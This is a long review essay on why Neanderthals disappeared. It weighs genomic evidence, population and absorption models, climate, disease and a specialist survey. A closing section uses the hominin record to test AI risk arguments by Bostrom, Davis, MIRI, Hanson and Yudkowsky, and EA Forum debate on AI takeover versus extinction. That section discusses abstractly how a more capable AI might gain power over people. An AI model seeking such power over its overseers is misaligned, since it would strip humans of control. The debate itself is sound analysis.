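The finding about mating between relatives therefore rests mainly on one new genome. But the earlier genome of a woman from Vindija, in Croatia, has a similar pattern. Together, her genome and the Goyet woman's show that close inbreeding was not universal among late Neanderthals. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* said the study's main limitation was that it covered only one region.

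Mitochondrial DNA shows a connection over a much larger area. According to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, nearly all late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus belonged to branches of one maternal lineage, with the exceptions of Thorin and the individual from Les Cottés. The study did not include the Couvin tooth. Regular contact could produce this pattern, but so could the recent spread of a single population whose groups then lost touch.

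### Sunghir and a fairer comparison

The best-known evidence that early modern humans had wider networks comes from Sunghir, in Russia. People there buried a man and, in another grave, two boys laid head to head, with ivory beads and spears. Part of another adult's thigh bone, filled with red ochre, lay beside one boy. In *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers* (2017), Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues sequenced DNA from all four.

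None of the people studied at Sunghir were close relatives, not even the two boys. Sikora and colleagues estimated an effective population size of about 200 to 500, similar to that of some recent hunter-gatherers, but found little sign of mating between relatives. They concluded that the people of Sunghir lived in small groups but found partners through a larger network, as recent hunter-gatherers do.

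However, the burials date from about 34,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after the last Neanderthals, so they can't show how early modern humans lived when the two populations met. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň are a better comparison, because they lived about 45,000 years ago.

| People | Years ago | What their DNA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals, Chagyrskaya | 59,000–51,000 | Community of perhaps 20, with women moving between groups |
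| Neanderthal, Mandrin ("Thorin") | 52,000–42,000 | Related parents; lineage isolated for perhaps 50,000 years |
| Neanderthals, Goyet and nearby sites | about 50,000–40,000 | Groups in contact; no recent inbreeding in the one genome suitable for the test |
| Early modern humans, Ranis and Zlatý kůň | about 45,000 | Effective size of about 300; relatives 230 km apart |
| Early modern humans, Sunghir | about 34,000 | Effective size of about 200–500; little inbreeding |

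The evidence that Neanderthals and early modern humans differed in everyday contact is much weaker than the evidence that Neanderthals were few. The Neanderthal woman from Goyet looks better connected than the Chagyrskaya Neanderthals, and the early modern human population at Ranis was about as small as the one at Sunghir. Early modern humans may usually have had larger networks, but comparing Siberian Neanderthals with Sunghir exaggerates the difference.

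DNA shows only who had children together. People can learn to make a new kind of spear from neighbours they never have children with, and they can have children with someone from another group without adopting that group's tools. A genetic network may therefore be larger or smaller than the network through which ideas spread.

### Were early modern humans friendlier?

Temperament, as well as population density, could explain a difference in contact. The anthropologist Brian Hare has argued that *Homo sapiens* domesticated itself, gradually becoming more tolerant of strangers because less aggressive people had more surviving children. Greater tolerance would have allowed larger networks, in which more technology could accumulate. On this view, Neanderthals could have reasoned just as well but had fewer people to learn from because they were warier of outsiders.

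Hare's argument draws on a fox experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. Belyaev's team bred only from the foxes that showed the least fear and aggression towards people. After several generations the foxes sought human company, and some had floppy ears or white patches. Hare proposed that selection against aggression had similar side effects in humans. In 2014 he and colleagues reported that *Homo sapiens* skulls from after about 80,000 years ago had smaller brow ridges and shorter faces than earlier ones.

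The comparison has problems. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected them for decades, and that some of the supposed side effects existed before his experiment. Human faces may also have become smaller for reasons unrelated to temperament, such as chance or changes in diet. Many early *Homo sapiens* had heavy brows, as Neanderthals did, so brow ridges are poor evidence of how either group treated strangers.

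In 2019 Matteo Zanella and colleagues studied BAZ1B, a gene that affects how the face develops. They found that many of the genes it influences carry changes that are common in living people and absent from Neanderthals. People with Williams syndrome, who lack one copy of BAZ1B and of more than 20 neighbouring genes, have distinctive faces and are often unusually friendly to strangers. This makes a link between face shape and friendliness plausible, but it doesn't show how friendly Neanderthals were, because a missing gene can have effects quite unlike those of an ordinary variant.

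In 2018, Judith Beier and colleagues compared skull injuries in Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans and found similar rates. This suggests that Neanderthals were not much more violent, but it is only a rough check because many of the injuries could have come from accidents.

Slimak and colleagues see the one-sided record of interbreeding as another possible sign of avoidance. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have now extended that record to 16 late Neanderthals, none with a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. But this pattern could have arisen without Neanderthals avoiding strangers. The children of mixed couples may have grown up in modern human groups, or they may have been less healthy in some populations than in others. Even if one side did avoid the other, the DNA can't show which.

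### Can we separate sociability from intelligence?

Some evidence suggests that social abilities are at least partly separate from general reasoning. People with Williams syndrome are friendly to strangers but usually have learning difficulties, so being open to strangers doesn't require strong reasoning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of learning from others and understanding what others wanted.

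The fox experiments make it harder to separate temperament from intelligence. Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that young foxes from the tame line were better at using human gestures to find hidden food than foxes from an unselected line, although nobody had bred them for that ability. Reduced fear had apparently made them better at a task that appears to test intelligence.

If human-level intelligence includes the ability to learn and communicate, a population that copied others less accurately would be less intelligent, even if its members were just as good at solving problems alone. Meeting fewer people because the land was cold and empty would not make a population less intelligent. Fear of strangers is harder to classify because it is a matter of temperament but would also reduce how much people learned. In Henrich's equation, less accurate copying raises α, and sparse settlement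 and fear of strangers both lower *N*, but any of the three could leave behind the same simple toolkit.

Learning also affects scores on reasoning tests. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Schooling and exposure to unfamiliar kinds of problems are likely causes. A Neanderthal who grew up among 20 people might therefore have scored lower on such a test than someone from a larger network, even with the same potential at birth.

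The best way to separate potential from upbringing would be to raise a Neanderthal child among early modern humans. Something close to this must have happened, because four of the early modern humans whose genomes Bossoms Mesa and colleagues discuss had Neanderthal ancestors only 4 to 10 generations earlier. If the children of those unions grew up with their *Homo sapiens* relatives, they learned enough to survive and have children of their own, but archaeologists have not yet found a grave or tool that shows how they compared with everyone else.

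## Population size, chance and absorption

A small population can lose difficult skills or die out. One bad winter can kill most of a group of 20, and a run of male births can leave the group with too few women to replace everyone who dies. Several researchers have built models in which Neanderthals as intelligent as early modern humans still disappear because of accidents like these or a steady trickle of newcomers.

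### Bands that die out at random

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes a simulation of hunter-gatherer bands in two regions, Africa and Europe. At the start, every African band is *Homo sapiens* and every European band is Neanderthal. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region takes over its territory. Occasionally, a copy of an African band takes over the territory of a European band instead. A band's species doesn't affect its chances, and the two species don't interbreed.

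The Neanderthals always disappear in this model. If the number of modern human bands in Europe falls to zero, more will eventually arrive from Africa. If the number of Neanderthal bands falls to zero, nobody can replace them. Both numbers rise and fall by chance, so sooner or later the Neanderthals reach zero, even if migration is very rare.

The researchers also let bands move in both directions, so either species could win. The species from the larger region then had an advantage roughly equal to the square of the ratio of the regions' sizes. With twice as many bands, it was about four times as likely to survive. This is because more bands migrate from the larger region, and each one that settles in the smaller region has fewer others to displace.

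Kolodny and Feldman tested whether chance could work quickly enough by assuming that the two species coexisted in Europe and the Levant for 12,000 years. With 100 bands of 50 people, they would reject chance only if a typical territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years, or 24 times in 12,000 years. The threshold would be about once every 200 years if the species coexisted for only 5,000 years, and about once every 110 years if they coexisted for 2,600. The recent traditional societies that the researchers cite had rates equivalent to once every 80 to 1,250 years, so chance could have worked quickly enough even in the shortest overlap. But most of those societies were settled farmers living in much larger groups.

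### How much can chance hide?

We can work out how large an advantage would have to be before it mattered in a model of this kind. Suppose that a newcomer band is *r* times as likely as a resident band to take over an empty territory. The chance that its descendants eventually hold all *N* territories is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*).

When *r* is exactly 1, the chance is simply 1/*N*. The table gives the results for 100 territories.

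| Newcomers compared with residents | Chance that one settled band takes over |
|---|---|
| 10% worse | 0.0003% |
| 1% worse | 0.6% |
| Equal | 1% |
| 1% better | 1.6% |
| 10% better | 9% |

A difference of 1% would hardly have mattered. Even newcomers who were slightly worse than the Neanderthals would have taken over after a couple of hundred bands had settled. Kolodny and Feldman similarly suggest that chance could have outweighed an advantage of up to 1% if the populations that met numbered only hundreds or thousands of people. But a 10% disadvantage would have made a takeover practically impossible.

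In the last row, even a band with a 10% advantage fails 91% of the time. The disappearance of early *Homo sapiens* groups in Europe, such as those at Ranis and Mandrin, therefore doesn't show that they had no advantage over Neanderthals.

This model does assume a difference between the species, either that there are more modern humans or that only they migrate. If there were more modern humans simply because Africa supported more people, population size is an alternative explanation to greater ability. But if they were numerous because they were better at getting food, their numbers resulted from an advantage that the model leaves unexplained.

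Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, simulated replacement by chance and by a fitter population. The two processes differed in the starting conditions they needed, how reliably they ended in replacement, how long they took and how population sizes changed along the way. They found that the archaeological and genetic evidence fitted a difference in fitness much better than chance. "Fitness" here means success in surviving and reproducing, for whatever reason, so a population can be fitter without being more intelligent.

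### Extinction without competitors

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans for up to 10,000 years. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that they were in no way inferior. Under good conditions the population grew by about 0.8% a year. The researchers then added problems that conservation biologists study in endangered animals.

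One was inbreeding, which makes a child more likely to inherit the same harmful variant from both parents. Most people carry a few variants that are harmless in a single copy but can kill a child who inherits two. If Neanderthals carried as many of these as living people are estimated to, inbreeding would have threatened only populations that started with 50 members. The team concluded that inbreeding alone was unlikely to have ended the Neanderthals.

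*Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* presents evidence that inbreeding harmed at least one group. The bones of 13 related Neanderthals showed 17 congenital anomalies, including vertebrae that had not closed properly. But this was only one family, and the Neanderthal woman from Goyet showed no sign of having closely related parents.

Allee effects turned out to be more dangerous. These are problems that get worse as a population thins out: partners are harder to find, and there are fewer people to help with hunting or childcare. Vaesen and his colleagues used the equation

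*E* = 0.33 × *N* / (*N* + *A*)

where *E* is the share of women who give birth in a year, *N* is the number of people, and *A* is the strength of the effect. If *A* is zero, a woman has a child about every three years. For a population that started with 1,000 people, all ten simulations ended in extinction once *A* reached 301. At that value the interval between births is about four years at first. It rises to 4.9 years when 500 people are left and to 12 years when 100 are left, so the decline feeds on itself.

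The researchers point out that a birth interval of four years is ordinary, since averages among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Recent groups with long intervals have survived, presumably with lower death rates than those in the model, so the interval alone doesn't show that Neanderthals were likely to die out. Nobody has measured *A* for any human population. The researchers found the values that caused extinction and then asked whether the resulting birth intervals looked realistic.

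For a large population, the values look much less realistic. With 70,000 people, the model needed an interval of 3.84 years, which corresponds to an *A* of about 18,700, meaning that a population of that size would have only half the normal number of births. It's hard to see why so many people would have such trouble finding partners, unless they lived in isolated groups.

*Living on the edge*, another population model from 2019, also finds that small changes were enough to cause extinction. In the model, Neanderthals disappeared within 2,000 years when survival among the youngest children fell by less than 1.5%, and in 10,000 years when it fell by 0.4%. Such a small change would leave no visible trace in a cave, so archaeologists could hardly confirm or refute it.

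Timing is the main problem for any explanation that leaves out modern humans. Neanderthals had survived in small numbers for almost 400,000 years. If they were equally likely to die out at any time in that period, the chance that they would do so in a particular 5,000 years, such as the 5,000 after modern humans arrived, was only a little over 1%. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups. This could have isolated these groups from one another and made every problem of small populations worse, even if modern humans took none of their food.

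### How many Neanderthals were there?

Estimates of the number of Neanderthals alive at one time run from 5,000 to 70,000. Their effective population size was only about 3,000 to 3,900 for most of their history, according to research that Vaesen's team cites. A few short crashes could explain much of this difference, because small generations count heavily in the calculation. If a population numbers 10,000 for 190 generations and 100 for ten, its effective size over the whole period is

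200 / (190/10,000 + 10/100) = about 1,700

although it was six times as large for 95% of the time.

The European Neanderthal population seems to have crashed about 65,000 years ago. In 2026, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reported that nearly all late Neanderthals shared a maternal lineage that had spread after this crash. A maternal lineage can also become common by chance without a crash, but a crash would fit the low genetic diversity of late Neanderthals.

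The collapse came some 15,000 years before the lasting expansion of *Homo sapiens* into Eurasia, so that expansion did not cause it. Neanderthals then recovered and repopulated the empty land. After another bad period 20,000 years later, modern humans could have repopulated it instead. This could have happened even if both species survived bad times equally well, as long as more modern humans than Neanderthals were nearby afterwards.

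Paul Mellars and Jennifer French argued in 2011 that the number of people in south-western France rose about tenfold between the last Neanderthals and the first modern humans. They counted sites from each period, compared the areas people had occupied, and measured how many stone tools and how much animal bone accumulated per thousand years. Modern human sites were more numerous, were often larger and held more remains. Multiplying these increases together gave the tenfold rise.

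Multiplication also magnifies errors. Three successive 2.15-fold increases produce a roughly tenfold rise, but if each figure is 30% too high, the true rise is only about 4.5-fold. Tamara Dogandžić and Shannon McPherron objected in 2013 that the measures were poor guides to population. People who make small tools, or who resharpen them differently, leave more pieces behind, and comparisons between layers also depend on how quickly sediment built up and how accurately the layers are dated. Mellars and French defended their result. Kolodny and Feldman give a wider range, a twofold to tenfold rise in many places.

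Even if the tenfold increase was real, its cause is still uncertain. Some of it may also have happened after the Neanderthals disappeared, and that part can't have helped displace them.

### When culture and numbers reinforce each other

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, combined competition for resources with the idea that larger populations maintain more elaborate culture. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species, in which each population grows until it and its rivals together have used up what the land can provide. They then made that limit, and the harm each species does to the other, depend on each population's level of culture.

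Culture and population size can reinforce each other. Suppose an area supports 1,000 people with simple tools and 3,000 with elaborate ones, and that preserving the skills to make elaborate tools takes at least 2,000 people. A population of 1,000 is too small to sustain the tools that would let it grow, while a population of 3,000 is large enough to keep the tools that support it. Both situations are stable, and the two populations can be equally intelligent.

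In this model, a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if the modern humans' culture was sufficiently more advanced. The group had to grow before that culture declined, because it was at first too small to maintain all of it. Replacement was therefore more likely when populations grew quickly and culture changed slowly.

The model explains how a cultural difference could grow, but not how it began. Gilpin and his colleagues found that replacement could occur whether the two species were equally able but had different cultures or differed in learning ability. Copying is another difficulty, because if Neanderthals could learn the newcomers' techniques, the gap would shrink, and in parts of Europe they had thousands of years to do so. They may have met modern humans too rarely to learn much, or some may have copied them and still been too few to avoid replacement.

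### Absorption, one per cent at a time

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by having children with modern humans. Suppose newcomers replace 1% of a local gene pool in every generation. In a community of 500 adults, that means one newcomer every five years. The local share of ancestry falls to 99% of its previous value each time, so after *g* generations it is

0.99^*g*.

After 400 generations, or 10,000 years at 25 years per generation, 1.8% remains. This can happen without anyone being killed or driven away, and without either population being more intelligent or having more children. The table shows how the remaining share changes with the rate.

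| Replaced per generation | Left after 2,500 years | After 5,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 13% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* uses the same basic rule but has the newcomers arrive in groups 50, 100 or 150 years apart. It follows a gene until 99% of people have two *Homo sapiens* copies, at which point only 0.5% of copies are Neanderthal. With newcomers arriving at a rate of 1% per generation, this would take about 13,000 years, which is within the 10,000 to 30,000 years that the researchers consider reasonable.

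They took that range from estimates of how long the two species had coexisted, rather than predicting it, and calculated that newcomers had to make up 0.8% to 8% of the local population at each arrival. For absorption to leave 1.8% within the final European overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years, newcomers would have had to replace about 2% to 4% of the local population per generation, still a small number of people.

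The 1.8% in the example is close to the 2% of Neanderthal DNA in living people outside Africa only by coincidence. The people of Ranis already had 2.9% about 45,000 years ago, from mixing that took place before or around the time their ancestors reached Europe. Europeans today have slightly less Neanderthal DNA than people in East Asia, but they would have noticeably more if Europe's Neanderthals had gradually turned into the later European population.

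Late Neanderthals are also less mixed than the absorption model implies. At 1% per generation, half of local ancestry would come from newcomers after only 69 generations, long before absorption was complete. None of the 16 late European Neanderthals tested so far had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. If a quarter of late Neanderthals had had one, the chance of finding none among 16 unrelated individuals would be 0.75¹⁶, or 1%. If only a tenth had, the chance would be 19%, so occasional mixing is still possible. The researchers who built the absorption model acknowledge this problem and suggest that the late individuals who still look genetically Neanderthal belonged to isolated groups.

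In 2011, Michael Barton and colleagues proposed a different way that Neanderthals could have been absorbed. In their simulations, described in ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change*, both populations responded to harsher conditions by travelling further for food, and so met more often. The more numerous modern humans slowly absorbed the Neanderthals. On this account, Neanderthals disappeared partly because they had adapted well. As with the dilution model, the genetic evidence makes it more likely that some Neanderthal groups were absorbed this way than that most were.

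### Climate and disease

Europe's climate changed abruptly many times between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and a severe cold phase began around when the last Neanderthals disappeared. But as *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* points out, Neanderthals had already lived through several hundred thousand years of such changes. Cold alone also doesn't explain why modern humans, whose ancestors came from warmer places, could stay there.

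Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, used climate simulations and the locations of archaeological sites to map the conditions in which each population lived. Both populations used similar environments. In a mild phase shortly before Neanderthals disappeared, they could have spread over a large area, but their range shrank while that of modern humans grew. The team therefore favoured competition over climate as the explanation. One weakness is that the team identified the populations mainly by their tools, and archaeologists have since had to reassign some of those tools.

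In 2020, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared the explanations by simulating Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spreading across a changing Eurasia, with and without abrupt climate shifts, interbreeding and competition. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, only competition could reproduce the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. Competition in the model meant that *Homo sapiens* made better use of the available food. That advantage could have come from hunting methods, resistance to disease or higher fertility, and the simulation could not distinguish between them. Its conclusion about interbreeding depends on how often the simulated populations mixed.

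Climate may still have affected how long competition lasted. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* estimates how many plant-eating animals each region could support. Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for longer where food was plentiful and reliable. Where it was scarce or unstable, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon afterwards. Poor conditions could therefore have eliminated some Neanderthal groups before they had any competitors, and left others with less food to share.

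Disease might explain both why modern humans took so long to expand and why they then expanded so quickly. Gili Greenbaum and colleagues suggested in 2019 that each population carried infections to which the other had little resistance, and that this kept them apart in the Levant for tens of thousands of years. On this account, interbreeding then spread genes for resistance, and modern humans, who came from the tropics and probably carried more diseases, would have been free of this barrier first. *Living on the edge* questions whether disease could have caused the whole extinction. If infections had killed an extra 10% of infants everywhere, Neanderthals would have disappeared much faster than they did. They also lived too far apart for an epidemic to reach them all.

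### What palaeoanthropologists think

For *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each factor on a list had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. At least one of these questions was answered by 216 people. The table gives some of the results. A larger standard deviation means respondents disagreed more.

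| Factor | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 | 1.36 |
| Climate | 3.20 | 1.72 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 | 1.83 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 | 1.59 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 | 1.88 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 | 1.81 |
| Physical advantages of modern humans | 1.51 | 1.56 |

Respondents clearly favoured population size, and they rated cognitive advantages second to last of the eleven factors the survey named. But their ratings for cognition varied widely, so the average hides a real disagreement. Researchers on both sides had accused each other of political bias, so the team also tested whether respondents' views about hierarchy and equality predicted their views about Neanderthals. They found no meaningful connection.

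The team emailed 622 researchers who had recently published on Neanderthals, and 29% of those who received the invitation replied. The other respondents came through Twitter. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The categories also overlap, since someone could believe that modern humans were more numerous because they were better organised, and rate both factors highly. The survey is a good record of what specialists thought in 2020, but a high rating for population size doesn't mean they had ruled out the factors that determine it.

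### Several disappearances, one expansion

If chance explains why Neanderthals disappeared, it also has to explain why Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* disappeared while *Homo sapiens* spread from western Europe to Australia. If each of these four contests had been a coin toss, *Homo sapiens* would have won them all only 6% of the time.

That calculation is too simple. DNA shows that modern humans met Neanderthals and Denisovans, but no evidence shows that they met either of the small island species. At even odds, they would have won two contests out of two a quarter of the time. The contests also weren't independent, because a population that had grown large before it left Africa would have had the same advantage in numbers everywhere it went. If that advantage gave it a 90% chance of winning each contest, it would have won all four 66% of the time.

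The speed and extent of the expansion are harder to attribute to chance. Kolodny and Feldman also ran a version of their model in which only neighbouring bands could replace each other. With 100 bands, each territory typically changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals disappeared, compared with 694 times with 500 bands. If territories changed hands every 250 years, the process would take 7,000 years with 100 bands and more than 170,000 with 500. The results varied widely, and they had to guess how many routes modern humans could take across Europe. Still, a boundary that moves at random takes a very long time to cross a continent, and *Homo sapiens* spread across several within perhaps 15,000 years.

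So modern humans probably had some advantage by about 50,000 years ago, even if only in numbers. It must have worked in very different places, from the cold grasslands of Siberia to tropical islands, so it was unlikely to be a special skill in hunting reindeer. It probably didn't depend on the art and tools of Upper Palaeolithic Europe either. Kolodny and Feldman note that the full set of these appears in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years after modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals. Earlier expansions had failed, so the advantage was either new or had previously been too small to matter.

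Greater intelligence would fit this description, but so would more surviving children, warmer clothing, boats, wider networks, greater resistance to disease, or a larger population to draw on. The pattern can't show whether people inherited the advantage or learned it, or whether it belonged to individuals or to the way they lived together.

Similar replacements have happened within *Homo sapiens*. In 2018, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported that people from continental Europe began arriving in Britain about 4,400 years ago and that their ancestry replaced about 90% of the island's gene pool within a few hundred years. The earlier inhabitants included the people who put up the great stones at Stonehenge. Archaeologists still debate whether disease, migration or something else caused the change, but they don't seriously consider a difference in intelligence as an explanation.

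## How arguments about AI use the hominin record

Many arguments about AI attribute the success of the human species as a whole to its greater intelligence, although archaeologists don't explain the replacement of Britain's earlier inhabitants that way. The best-known of these arguments compare people with living animals, and Neanderthals come up mainly in online discussions.

### Bostrom's argument from a small difference

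In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to mental faculties only slightly greater than those of other animals. These faculties allowed people to pass on culture more effectively, and culture gave them their power. He argues that if such a slight advantage made humans dominant, a machine with substantially greater intelligence could become extremely powerful.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states the last step more directly, as the claim that AI systems would have more power and resources than people because they would be far more intelligent. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) The article then lists gaps in the overall case, though its writer thinks further argument might fill them.

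A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book questioned an earlier step, saying it isn't obvious that general intelligence made people better at passing on culture. Improvements specific to storing and communicating information could have done so instead. Herrmann's tests support this objection, since the young children clearly outdid chimpanzees only on the social tasks.

But the objection doesn't show that machines would be harmless. Computers already store and copy information more accurately than people do. If cultural transmission was the source of human power, a machine with ordinary human intelligence might become powerful by accumulating knowledge faster than any human society can.

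### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes the link between intelligence and power. He accepts that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity preceded a spectacular gain in human power, but points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to be to a person as a person is to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no corresponding power.

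Brain volume roughly tripled between the australopiths and the first *Homo sapiens*, who were nevertheless still hunter-gatherers. Human power then increased enormously without any further growth in the brain. Bostrom's defenders could reply that brains had to reach a certain level before culture could accumulate quickly. That would explain the delay, but it would also mean that nobody could predict a gain in power from the size of a gain in intelligence.

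The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a response titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It denies that Bostrom's argument needs power to rise in proportion to intelligence. People's intelligence and accumulated knowledge give them a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, although human power has limits. An AI could have the same kind of advantage over people without being all-powerful.

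The article also suggests using "intelligence" to mean the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or a particular environment. It accepts that defining intelligence as a kind of power makes the link between the two trivial. This definition may be useful for discussing machines, but it doesn't help to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. To call early modern humans more intelligent in this sense, we would first have to rule out that they prevailed because Africa supported a larger population.

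MIRI's main reply to the elephant example is that differences between animal brains are a poor guide to machines. An AI might think a million times faster than a person, and no elephant has that advantage over a mouse. Many of the possible routes to superintelligence would also be difficult for evolution to follow, so their absence in nature is only weak evidence that they are impossible. This is a reasonable answer to Davis, but it also weakens Bostrom's argument, because if nature is a poor guide to machines, we can't learn much about them from the human advantage over chimpanzees either.

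### Yudkowsky's hominids and chimpanzees

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about human origins in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

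Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains" is an imaginary conversation between two observers, the Believer and the Skeptic, who have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that brains and language will soon produce complex machines much faster than evolution can. The Skeptic asks whether the hominids' hand axes can compare with "the majesty of a dividing cell".

The Skeptic also asks why only the hominids should take off. Chimpanzees separated from them just a few million years ago and share about 95% of their genome, so the Skeptic argues that they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth. He suggests several reasons why a small difference in brains might have such a large effect, including a critical threshold, but admits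 that the causes are hard to separate.

In this conversation, "hominids" are a single line that surpasses the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky does not mention that several kinds of hominin lived at the same time. The Skeptic's question would have been much harder to answer if it had been about Neanderthals. They were genetically far closer to us than chimpanzees are, they made birch tar and probably fire, and they had children with early modern humans. Explaining an idea to a Neanderthal was probably worth the effort at least sometimes.

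In a later post, Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose through a cascade, in which each improvement made the next more likely. Better understanding of others might have led to better self-understanding, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. He warned that he was not speaking with authority and had a sample of one.

Other hominins could enlarge that sample. Neanderthal brains grew considerably after the split from our own ancestors, so at least two lines kept evolving larger brains separately. The brains of *Homo floresiensis*'s ancestors may have shrunk on their island. A cascade may therefore explain why several hominins became unlike chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why only one of them survived.

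### Hanson on the spread of new ideas

Hanson agreed that the first to make a major innovation can gain a great deal, but argued that such gains had become smaller over time. He had set out the reasons earlier that year. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, lists four occasions when growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He gives three possible reasons why early adopters gained less each time:

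- Fewer generations now pass while the population or economy doubles, so the leaders have less time to outbreed everyone else before others catch up.
- People have become better at sharing information, so an idea can spread without its inventors replacing those who lack it.
- Groups that depend on one another are harder to displace. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little compared with the rest of western Europe. Western Europe gained much more compared with outsiders.

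The first reason is easiest to see with numbers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts the human population at about 10,000 at the start of the 2 million years of hunting and gathering and about 4 million at the end. That is a 400-fold increase, or log₂(400) = 8.6 doublings, so one doubling took about 230,000 years, or 8,000 generations. If a group's advantage lasted for only a tenth of that time and made it grow 1% faster per generation, its size relative to its neighbours would increase by

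1.01⁸⁰⁰ = about 2,900 times.

But the increase from 10,000 to 4 million combines all the humans of those 2 million years, including *Homo erectus*, Neanderthals and early modern humans. The total would look much the same whether one population replaced the others or they all grew together, so the total can't show how much the first hominins with a particular ability gained from it.

The main issue in the debate was information sharing. Hanson argued that species boundaries block the transfer of useful genes. When "protohumans stumbled on key brain innovations", they could not pass them to chimpanzees, so the innovations could spread only as humans did. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because others could copy them. He expected AI projects to leak information too, and asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to others.

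Yudkowsky replied that AIs might share improvements with one another, but people could not use them. A person can learn to use a better tool but can't install a better method of thinking or faster neurons. A reader of Hanson's earlier post objected that developers can keep an AI's code on their own servers, where competitors would find it very hard to copy.

Neanderthals are a useful test of Hanson's argument because they and early modern humans could share much more with each other than chimpanzees and people can. DNA passed between them in both directions, and some techniques may have too. If better sharing protects groups that are behind, Neanderthals should have fared better than chimpanzees, but only chimpanzees still exist as a separate population.

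One possible explanation is that similar populations can learn from each other but also need the same things. Neanderthals and early modern humans hunted the same animals, while chimpanzees lived mainly on fruit in African forests. For AI, this suggests asking how much machines would need the land and energy people use, as well as how freely ideas would spread.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains could change Hanson's mind, because it might show that a single large innovation can transform a system's performance. The TKTL1 experiments once looked like evidence of such an innovation, but the UK Biobank results make it less likely that any one change was decisive.

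### Neanderthals on the Effective Altruism Forum

The arguments about AI that use Neanderthals most directly come from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their time and money. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) disagreed with many parts of the usual case for existential risk from AI and wanted a representative version to respond to.

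A participant in the discussion imagined that scientists brought back Neanderthals, made them smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society, until there were enough of them to defeat everyone else if they joined forces. The participant doubted that they would exterminate us, at least in the near to medium term, even if their values differed considerably from ours. The participant therefore argued that anyone who predicts extinction, whether from these Neanderthals or from AI, should describe a plausible way for it to happen.

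Another participant, who distinguished taking over the world from killing everyone, thought an AI takeover reasonably likely but extinction unlikely even after one. To this participant, a takeover by Neanderthals didn't seem very bad, which suggests one limit of the thought experiment. People may trust the imaginary Neanderthals because they are human, with human needs and feelings that an AI might lack.

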